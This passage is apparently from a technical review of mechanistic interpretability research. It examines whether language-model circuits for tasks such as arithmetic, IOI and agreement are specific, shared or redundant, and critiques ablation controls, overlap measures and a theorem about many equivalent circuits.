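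To check this, the researchers let the size vary and took the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85. This rule shrinks the spelling circuit and enlarges the arithmetic one. In Qwen3-8B, scores across tasks fell, most of all for the spelling circuits, and the separation between language and arithmetic became clearer, even though the larger arithmetic circuit could include more of the parts that language tasks need. Doubling the budget to 5 percent had left the broad pattern unchanged, so checking a second fixed size would not have revealed the problem.

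One ability therefore appeared to be contained in the other largely because of padding. The discarded edges did raise the spelling score from somewhere above 0.85 to 0.98, though, and a stricter threshold would bring some of them back. Some real sharing is also likely, because the model has to read the expression for both spelling and calculation. Removing the discarded edges from the full model would show what they do. If arithmetic gets worse and spelling hardly changes, they are arithmetic parts that were included only because the budget had room for them.

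### Separate tasks or separate families of tasks?

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models are organised by ability, with largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic. If so, language circuits should also resemble one another, but in the table they often don't. The category circuit is closer to arithmetic than to the other language tasks, scoring 0.29 on sums but 0.07 on verb agreement and 0.08 on pronouns.

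An earlier and broader comparison had the same difficulty. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) divided tasks into formal ones, which concern the form of language, and functional ones, which use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and the functional tasks included IOI, Greater-Than and naming a country's capital. The researchers used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and took the smallest circuit that was at least 85 percent faithful, a rule much like the adaptive one.

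The median Jaccard overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and only 0.15 between two formal ones. The low overlap between the groups therefore does not show a special boundary between them. Purely symbolic arithmetic had overlaps similar to those of the other functional tasks.

Setting circuit size by faithfulness did not make containment reliable either, because larger circuits tended to contain more of the others, whichever group they came from. Circuits ranged from 0.71 percent of the edges for verb agreement to 3 percent for a task about the colours of objects. The large circuit for naming categories, a formal task, covered many functional circuits that did not cover it.

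Some of the overlap comes from parts that every task uses. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and that most of the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another. When they left out these shared parts, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The shared parts may also help explain why language circuits can do some arithmetic, although neither study tested this.

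The transfer tests gave some support for two groups. The median score was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran on another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran on another functional task, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the groups. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. The grouping was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

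These differences are small compared with those in the two-route networks, where circuits worked almost perfectly within a route and little better than guessing across routes. The median within a group is 0.11, so even two formal circuits usually cannot do each other's task. The results fit many partly separate circuits better than two distinct systems, though formal tasks are somewhat closer to one another.

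Failed transfer also does not show how much of the machinery is separate. A circuit can fail because it lacks one crucial edge, as the plain EAP circuits for verb agreement did. If two circuits fail on each other's tasks, each lacks something the other's task needs, but they may still share most of their important parts. The two-route study's ablations of the full network gave separate evidence on this point. An equivalent test for arithmetic and language would remove the edges specific to each circuit from the full model and measure performance on both tasks.

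## Six tasks in five models: circuits made of shared parts

The comparisons of arithmetic and language relied on running circuits in isolation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead removed each task's circuit from the full model and measured the damage to every task. When they built the circuits from whole components, removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Much of a circuit built this way seems to consist of parts the model needs for almost any task.

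### From single prompts to a task circuit

The six tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. The five models are Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

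Li and Subramani first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They scored every node with EAP-IG and kept the top $K$ percent. They then repeated this with relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies a change in activation by a slope, but takes the slope from a simplified model whose nonlinear steps behave like linear ones. The nodes were components in one set of experiments and single MLP neurons in another. A task's circuit contains every node that appears in at least a share $P$, the consensus threshold, of its per-prompt circuits $C_1,\dots,C_n$:

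$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{\#\{i : c \in C_i\}}{n} \ge P \right\}.$$

A circuit is consistent if the same nodes recur from prompt to prompt. Reuse measures this as the average share of a per-prompt circuit that lies in the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure necessity, they set the circuit's outputs to zero and recorded accuracy on 200 new prompts. They compared this with the accuracy after removing a random set $R$ from outside the circuit, meant to have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

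$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus S_P)}{\text{acc}(M)}.$$

The control matters because removing many parts of any kind does some harm. Finally, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$, in percentage points, after removing the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B .$$

If removing the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition and removing each of the other five costs 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. The main results use $K = 10$ and $P = 50$ percent:

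| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

On average, component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are the reverse. Some results differ from these averages. RelP's gap for components is about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. Removing IOI's neuron circuit doesn't lower accuracy on IOI at all.

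### What a random control can show

Most circuits easily beat a random set of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets, and every circuit beat all 100. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate their circuits, cutting the IOI circuit lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. But a random set will usually miss the parts that every task needs, so a circuit made only of those parts would also beat it. Comparing a circuit with other tasks' circuits is a better test of whether it is specific to its task.

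Comparing against a few random sets may not be enough either. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) removed sets of neurons tied to 16 different constructs and compared the damage with that from removing 320 random sets. In the fully trained model, only 8 of the 16 removals did more damage than every random removal, because a few random sets happened to include neurons that much of the model depends on.

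Li and Subramani's control has a problem in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads. The EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a control that is supposed to contain 24. The circuit's high necessity may partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

### Why component circuits look alike

The same count explains much of the overlap in Gemma. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, they must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.85 regardless of the tasks. EAP-IG's circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical in these models.

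The overlap is lower in Llama and Qwen, yet the specificity gaps are still close to zero, possibly because the circuits are too large for this test. If removing another task's circuit already reduces accuracy to guessing or to zero, removing the task's own circuit cannot do more harm. At $K = 1$ percent, the addition circuit is specific in most of the models, so at least some of the missing specificity comes from removing so much of the model at once.

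The circuits also depended on the search method, and they resembled one another more when they shared a method than when they shared a task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks highly for every task, and they make up more than 90 percent of its Gemma circuits, compared with 19 to 62 percent of RelP's. RelP also takes its slope only at the corrupted prompt, as in denoising. This may add to the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues found that noising and denoising keep different parts.

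To find out which components' removal causes the damage, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and those in only one circuit. For this test they used only components that appear in every per-prompt circuit. Removing the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing the components in only one circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task, or more, and for Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors it did little more harm than removing a random set. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the search or relevant but unable to support the task alone. Redundancy could produce the same result if the rest of the network can make up for the loss.

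Addition is the exception, because removing its own components reduces accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. A component circuit can therefore contain dedicated parts as well as shared ones, but the average gap of 0.7 points doesn't reveal the dedicated ones.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attend from the last token of the prompt. Head 4.10 is an attention sink, meaning that it sends most of its attention to the start-of-text marker, as heads often do when they have no relevant information to move. Head 15.18 attends to the tokens that matter for the task, giving 34 percent of its attention to the digits in addition and 47 percent to the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the marker and the prompt. Li and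 Subramani didn't examine what the 14 MLP blocks do, so their role as general infrastructure is plausible but untested. It is consistent with Hanna and colleagues' finding that every circuit they compared included all the MLP blocks.

### How the unit changes the size

The five models have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The choice of unit also affects circuit size within a single MLP block, which computes thousands of neuron activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for subject–verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using either the activations or the entries of the output vector. The circuits found using activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the block's nonlinear function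 acts on each activation separately, which encourages training to align useful quantities with single neurons. No similar pressure applies to the entries of the output vector.

With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced agreement almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Li and Subramani's per-prompt circuits contain between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons at $K = 10$ percent, and more than 2,000 even at 1 percent. Reuse gives every neuron equal weight, so the many unimportant neurons that change from prompt to prompt could hide a small core that recurs. Arora and colleagues found one candidate for such a core in prompts such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 prompts.

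A consensus circuit's size also depends on how alike the prompts are. In Gemma 2 2B, each per-prompt circuit has about 24,000 neurons, but the consensus circuit has 173 for the hard ARC questions and 6,874 for CopyColors. CopyColors prompts follow a template while each ARC question has its own wording, which probably explains most of this fortyfold difference. Jaccard overlap is a nearly useless measure here because the two circuits differ so much in size that it cannot exceed 0.03.

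The evidence from removal is much stronger. Removing the 173 neurons reduces accuracy on the hard ARC questions by more than half, to chance or below. The other tasks' circuits are about fifteen times larger on average, but removing them reduces accuracy on these questions by only about 30 percent. Size can't explain this difference, since removing the smaller circuit lowers accuracy more.

Li and Subramani also built circuits from learned features in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. These circuits had 226 features on average, compared with 2,242 neurons in the neuron circuits. The two kinds were about equally necessary and specific, with specificity gaps of 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. But much of the tenfold difference in size comes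 from how many components the search was set to keep. For each prompt, it kept 10 percent of all neurons, but only 10 percent of the roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

Feature circuits were only somewhat more consistent than neuron circuits, with a mean reuse of 17.3 percent compared with 9.4 percent. The recurring features can also be the wrong ones to study. On IOI, removing the 256 features that recur in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that choose the name vary from prompt to prompt.

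### Two kinder accounts of reuse

Earlier studies treated shared parts as a sign that a model reuses the same procedure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. In that task, the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must give the colour of one object. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, 25 of which are in both, a Jaccard overlap of 78 percent. The IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head. The Colored Objects circuit instead has three content gatherer heads, which pass the identity of the object in the question to the movers.

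GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6 percent of these questions right, usually because it picks another colour from the list. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, as they attend to the wrong name in IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, with no new mistakes. The gain alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the intervention itself identified the wrong colours. The later mover heads provide stronger evidence, because they responded as the IOI circuit predicts, paying less attention to the wrong colours and contributing about three times as much to the right answer.

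The overlap between circuits varies with the tasks and the model. Only 17 percent of the Greater-Than circuit's components are also in the IOI circuit, and 22 percent are in the Colored Objects circuit. IOI and Colored Objects share fewer heads in larger models. They have five of their ten most important heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads in XL still act as movers on both tasks, so a model can repeat a function without reusing the same parts.

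Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for reuse of circuit parts in a small transformer trained on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying or reversing it. They found each circuit by learning a mask over the entries of the attention and MLP outputs. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, while the circuit for prepending one string to another was the largest, with 39 percent of all entries. Given these sizes, some of the nesting is due to chance.

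Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but their union did so with 78 percent accuracy. This suggests that circuits contain parts that work in new combinations. Joining circuits can also reduce accuracy. The reversing circuit alone reversed strings with 96 percent accuracy, but this fell to 45 percent when it was joined to the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols. The union is larger than either circuit, so a fair test of the echo result would add as many random entries to the repeating circuit as the reversing circuit added, and check whether it can echo.

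### A reusable function or general infrastructure?

Li and Subramani object that such studies don't separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who showed that overlap with unrelated tasks is low. They also left the MLP blocks running when they traced IOI and Colored Objects, so their 78 percent overlap excludes the parts that make up most of Li and Subramani's shared core.

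The specificity gap cannot distinguish a reusable function from general infrastructure because it averages over all the other tasks. If two of the six tasks share a function, removing it harms both and lowers both gaps, much as removing general infrastructure would. A full table of every circuit's effect on every task would be more informative, because removing a reusable function should harm only the tasks that need it, while removing infrastructure should harm them all.

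*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates why tests of sharing need unrelated tasks for comparison. Removing the heads most important for translation also weakened performance on monolingual questions more than removing random heads from the same layers did. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence of reused computation, but heads that every task needs would give the same result. Such heads do not explain all sharing, however. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), 73 percent of the heads that represent a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, while unrelated tasks often used different heads.

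Tasks may also share only the final step of producing an answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between two tasks but could not attribute it to shared reasoning, since both required a yes-or-no answer. ARC and CopyColors have the same problem because the model answers both with a letter. Researchers could change the answer format of one task and check whether the overlap remains.

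Another test is to move a part's activity into a different prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a head in a Qwen model that is necessary for calculating with times and carries readable information about the task. Moving its activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. The addition answer became more likely, but its probability rose even more in a control that moved activity between prompts with the same operation. The head therefore carried general information about the prompt rather than the operation.

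In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) found heads that look more like a reusable function. They gave Gemma-2-9B prompts containing three facts and a question about whether one of them was true. Editing an early activation made the model answer about the second fact when the question was about the first. Two later heads also switched to the second fact, whose share of their response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other. These heads seem to pass on whichever fact the task requires. But restoring either head's original output reversed less than 2 percent of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither performs this function alone.

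## Nearly disjoint circuits for one task

Circuits for different tasks often contain the same components. Circuits for a single task can also differ in nearly all their edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that both answer every prompt correctly and have a Jaccard overlap of only 4.1 percent. (This is not the group that sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates.)

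They see this as evidence against what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that a model performs each task with a single mechanism, or nearly so, in one special set of parts. They think most circuit research assumes this without stating it, for example when a benchmark gives search methods higher scores for finding the smallest circuit. They propose instead the distributive dense circuit hypothesis, which holds that many circuits with little overlap reproduce the same behaviour equally well. If they are right, the size of any one circuit indicates little about how much machinery the model has for the task. They distinguish their finding from backup heads and the Hydra effect, where some parts compensate after others are damaged, because they believe the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model.

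### A search that avoids earlier circuits

Their search extends DiscoGP, which learns a number $l_e$ for every edge $e$. The function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Deleted edges carry zeros, and Chen and colleagues call a circuit that still works under this zero ablation a sheaf. The search minimises

$$L = L_{\text{fid}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}.$$

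The fidelity term $L_{\text{fid}}$ is low when the circuit gives the right answers. The completeness term $L_{\text{rest}}$ rewards a circuit if the rest of the network performs badly without it, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains. The other two terms are

$$L_{\text{size}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e), \qquad L_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

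where $E$ contains all edges and $R$ those of circuits already found. A new edge costs the search $\lambda_s$ and an old one $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$, so it reuses an old edge only if that edge helps enough to justify the surcharge.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

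The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, so the real circuits share about twice as many as expected by chance, even though the search penalised shared edges. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. This pair is also the least similar that the researchers found. In a separate series of 20 runs with the penalty, the first two circuits overlap by 12.9 percent, and the circuits from two runs without the penalty overlap by 18.5 percent.

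The two circuits have nearly disjoint sets of connections, but a researcher who compared their nodes would have called them similar. Each circuit includes about 70 percent of the model's nodes, and their overlap in nodes is 64 percent, somewhat above the 54 percent expected by chance.

The same search found pairs of circuits for other tasks. For six kinds of grammatical agreement, such as continuing "Margaret is describing" with "herself", and for a mixture of the six, the overlaps were 5 to 8 percent and the accuracies were 91 to 100 percent. For completing Python documentation, the edge overlap was 11 percent, but the node overlap was 93 percent.

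### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. The IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 percent accuracy. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all 20. The other tasks had between 9 and 37 edges common to all runs. Pythia-160M showed the same pattern, although its IOI circuits were larger and less accurate, averaging 2,215 edges and 80 percent accuracy.

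The runs seem to converge on a common core, although the researchers conclude that they do not. The number of shared IOI edges fell to 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the last four. Twenty random circuits of 929 edges would share none, and even three would share less than one on average. Twenty random circuits would also cover about 14,300 different edges, roughly twice as many as the real ones did, so the search kept returning to a limited pool.

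Those 11 edges are also nearly enough for the task, scoring above 90 percent when run alone. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit therefore add less than 10 percentage points together, and these are the edges that differ from run to run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some of them may be noise. Jaccard overlap weights every edge equally, so a low overlap could mean either two different mechanisms or the same small mechanism surrounded by different minor edges.

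### A three-edge circuit through a negative head

The researchers tested every subset of the 11 edges and found a three-edge circuit that scores 86.7 percent on its own. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the right answer in the intact model. Chen and colleagues do not mention this, though such a head is surprising to find at the centre of a successful circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that automated searches tend to miss the negative heads because these heads harm performance. Their searches for a high logit difference missed the heads entirely, and their searches for a low KL divergence found them only at very small thresholds.

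Zero ablation is a likely explanation. In the three-edge circuit, the queries and keys of head 10.7 receive no information from the prompt, so the head should attend equally to every position. It then lowers the score of each name roughly in proportion to how often the name occurs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more, and "Mary" ends up with the higher score. The isolated circuit would therefore solve the task by counting names, whereas in the intact model the head attends mostly to "Mary".

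This explanation is untested, but the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts could test it. On DoubleIO both names occur twice, so the three-edge circuit should perform at about chance. On TripleIO "Mary" occurs three times, so the circuit should usually choose "John", although GPT-2 small still favours "Mary".

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
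|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three edges form a chain, and removing any one of them breaks it. The model still solves the task after any single removal, so the intact model can solve it without this chain. The edges look redundant at first because the model can lose any one of them but not two.

Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, also removing the edge into the head's value input lowers accuracy by 68 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. The second removal should make little difference, because the head can by then influence the answer only through the few components after it. The resulting accuracy is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names, and the model ranks the wrong name higher on more than two-thirds of the prompts. Repeating the removals with resample ablation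 would show whether setting the edges to zero itself pushes the model towards the wrong name.

The three edges matter much more in isolated circuits. Without them, the IOI circuits averaged 52.3 percent accuracy, and when the researchers banned all three edges, the search found no circuit above 80 percent. They argue that the edges are still dispensable because, when all the prompts have the same name order, the search succeeds without them.

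But fixing the name order makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name if the repeated name comes second in the opening clause, and always the second name if the repeated name comes first. A circuit can therefore score perfectly by choosing a position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these results do not show that an isolated circuit can do the whole IOI task without the three edges.

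### Is one circuit a spare for the other?

Removing circuit A lowers the model's accuracy to 46 percent, slightly below guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges (93 percent) and almost all the rest of the network remain. This suggests that B is not a spare for A, although both circuits are accurate and share few edges. If it were, the model should still do the task without A.

The 96 shared edges could account for this. Removing A removes them too, and B may not work without them. They probably include at least part of the three-edge chain, because both circuits score 100 percent and the search never found a circuit above 80 percent with the whole chain banned. Removing two edges of that chain lowers the full model's accuracy to about 31 percent, which is lower than after removing all 1,158 edges of A. The damage from removing A may therefore come from a handful of edges and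 be no evidence about the other thousand.

The search also makes this result more likely. Its completeness term favors a circuit A whose removal makes the rest of the network fail, and the easiest way to achieve that is to include a few edges that every route depends on. The 46 percent partly reflects what the researchers trained the mask to produce, so it is weak evidence that the intact model relies on A as a whole.

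Alternatively, B may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. With A removed, about 30,000 edges outside B remain active, and their disturbed signals may overwhelm B's output. B would then be sufficient in isolation but could not replace A in the full model.

The failure doesn't rule out redundancy either. The edges found only in A and those found only in B could still replace each other as long as the shared edges remain. The missing experiment is to keep the 96 shared edges in the full model and remove the 1,062 edges unique to A, then the 1,193 unique to B, then both sets. If the sets are redundant, removing either one should do little harm, but removing both should do a lot. If all three removals are harmless, the behaviour depends on the shared edges or on edges outside both circuits. If removing one set alone causes failure, the other set cannot replace it. The researchers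 would also need to remove the 96 shared edges alone, and random sets of matching sizes, to see how much damage any removal of that size causes.

Until someone runs this experiment, there is little evidence that both circuits are active in the intact model. Each circuit got its perfect score in a run where more than 96 percent of the edges carried zeros.

### Can a mask build a behaviour?

Choosing which edges to keep is a form of training, even though a learned mask does not change the weights. GPT-2 small has about $2^{7200}$ different sets of 1,158 edges, and the accuracy score measures only whether the right name scores higher than one wrong name. A search with that much freedom might assemble a working circuit from parts that the intact model never uses together.

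A learned mask can create an ability in an untrained network. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) took a transformer with random weights, which could not translate, and learned masks over the weights without changing them. The masked network scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, on one standard benchmark. With pretrained word embeddings it scored 34.14, which was 98 percent of a small trained transformer's score. However, these masks selected individual weights, which allows far more freedom than selecting edges between whole components.

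Experiments closer to circuit discovery give mixed results. Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits in "reset" networks that could not continue repeated sequences. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method that learns masks, could still partly imitate the behaviour there, especially with zero ablation. All the methods did much better on the trained network, so the masks also reflected real structure. *Break It Down* (2023) looked for separate subnetworks for parts of a task in image and language models. The apparent separation differed significantly from that in randomly initialised models in all but three sets of results.

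Chen and colleagues report no such control for their IOI circuits. One control would be to run their search on an untrained GPT-2. Another would be to search the trained model for a circuit that always chooses the wrong name. If that search also found a circuit that did its task 100 percent of the time, high accuracy would be poor evidence that a circuit reflects how the model works.

The paper's tests of other methods show how much the result depends on zero ablation and the scoring rule. The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, and the Edge Pruning runs differed only in the random seed.

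| Search on IOI | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, resample ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, matching all predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the task answer | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |

About half of an average ACDC circuit appears in every run with resample ablation, compared with about a seventh with zero ablation. With Edge Pruning, overlap also depends on the target. The two least similar circuits overlap by 34 percent when they have to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but by 6.4 percent when they only have to get the task answer right. The two IOI circuits with 4.1 percent overlap come from a search that combines zero ablation with a narrow target and also penalises overlap.

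Some disagreement remains under the stricter conditions, so zero ablation and narrow scoring don't explain all of it. EAP's circuits also changed when the researchers replaced only the names in the prompts, and the differences grew as they kept more edges. Those circuits performed relatively poorly, so they are weaker evidence that one task can have several equally good circuits.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* gives another reason to distrust scores from heavily ablated networks. It compared altered versions of published circuits, all of the same size, and counted how often the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better faithfulness score. For IOI this happened in 6.1 percent of pairs with resample ablation, 19.5 percent with zero ablation and 24.7 percent with mean ablation. For Greater-Than, zero ablation raised the figure from 4.4 to 53.4 percent. The comparison favours resample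 ablation somewhat, because the study also used it to measure performance on the new prompts. But restoring certain signals from the intact model reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors the researchers selected, which suggests that the circuits' altered surroundings partly caused them.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why tasks should have many circuits. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount $J_e(x)$ to the model's logits on prompt $x$, and ignores layer normalisation. It then assumes that two edge sets $E_A$ and $E_B$ exist that have little overlap and make nearly the same total contribution on every prompt:

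$$\max_x \left\| \sum_{e \in E_A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in E_B} J_e(x) \right\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

The theorem also assumes that running a circuit instead of the full model changes each logit by less than half the gap between the logits of the model's top two answers. The top answer then cannot change, so both circuits are as accurate as the model. The conclusion is sound but follows almost directly from the assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether such a pair of edge sets exists, which was its purpose.

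The proof tries to establish this by counting. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. Suppose each circuit has $s$ edges, no edge changes a logit by more than $B$, and the circuits have to agree on $D$ numbers, one for each logit on each prompt. The number of distinguishable outputs is then at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

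To guarantee that the matching circuits also have little overlap, the number of possible circuits divided by $K$ must exceed $1+V$, where $V$ is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap too much with any given one.

This condition is very hard to meet. The proof treats each head or MLP block as a single edge, so GPT-2 small has only 156 edges. Even with all 32,491 edges, circuits of 1,200 edges and an overlap of at most 4.1 percent, $K$ is at most about $2^{38}$. If $\delta$ is as large as the strongest edge's effect, each number has 2,401 distinguishable values, so the guarantee covers only three numbers. These could be one logit difference on each of three prompts, but an IOI test uses many more prompts.

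The calculation covers the worst case, so matching pairs may be far more common than it guarantees. If the edges' effects were scattered roughly at random, low-overlap pairs would probably exist for hundreds of outputs. The theorem does not prove this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

The counting argument also shows only that two circuits match each other, not that they match the full model. Two circuits that both produce nonsense can match perfectly. The proof includes the claim that the matching pair stays close to the full model, but does not derive it from the counting argument. The subset-sum argument therefore makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show that a real task has two accurate, nearly disjoint circuits.

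### Reporting how much a circuit varies

Given these disagreements, researchers can treat a circuit as an estimate with a margin of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this error for EAP and its variants in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average overlap was 0.799.

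Some of the variation comes from the model and some from the search. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's effect exactly, by patching the edge on one prompt at a time. The effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied by more than their average, so the approximation adds a lot of noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method, CEAP, that substantially reduces the variation between samples of prompts. The paper attributes the variation between differently worded prompts to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different templates.

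Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They describe this threshold as tentative, and it is hard for small circuits to meet. If two six-edge circuits differ in one edge, their overlap is only 0.71. In one of the study's comparisons, the Llama circuits for IOI had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Differences between inaccurate circuits are not evidence that a task has several good ones. The researchers also note that instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it, since better estimates might remove some of the variation.

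Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee that small changes to the prompts will not change the circuit. Their method deletes each prompt at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs an ordinary search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge if the estimated chance of selecting it is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and rejects it if the chance of leaving it out is above $\tau$. For edges in between, it makes no decision and leaves them out of the circuit. With 99.9 percent confidence, each decision to keep or reject an edge then stays the same after any

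$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers one changed prompt. Higher deletion rates allow more changes but leave each search with less data.

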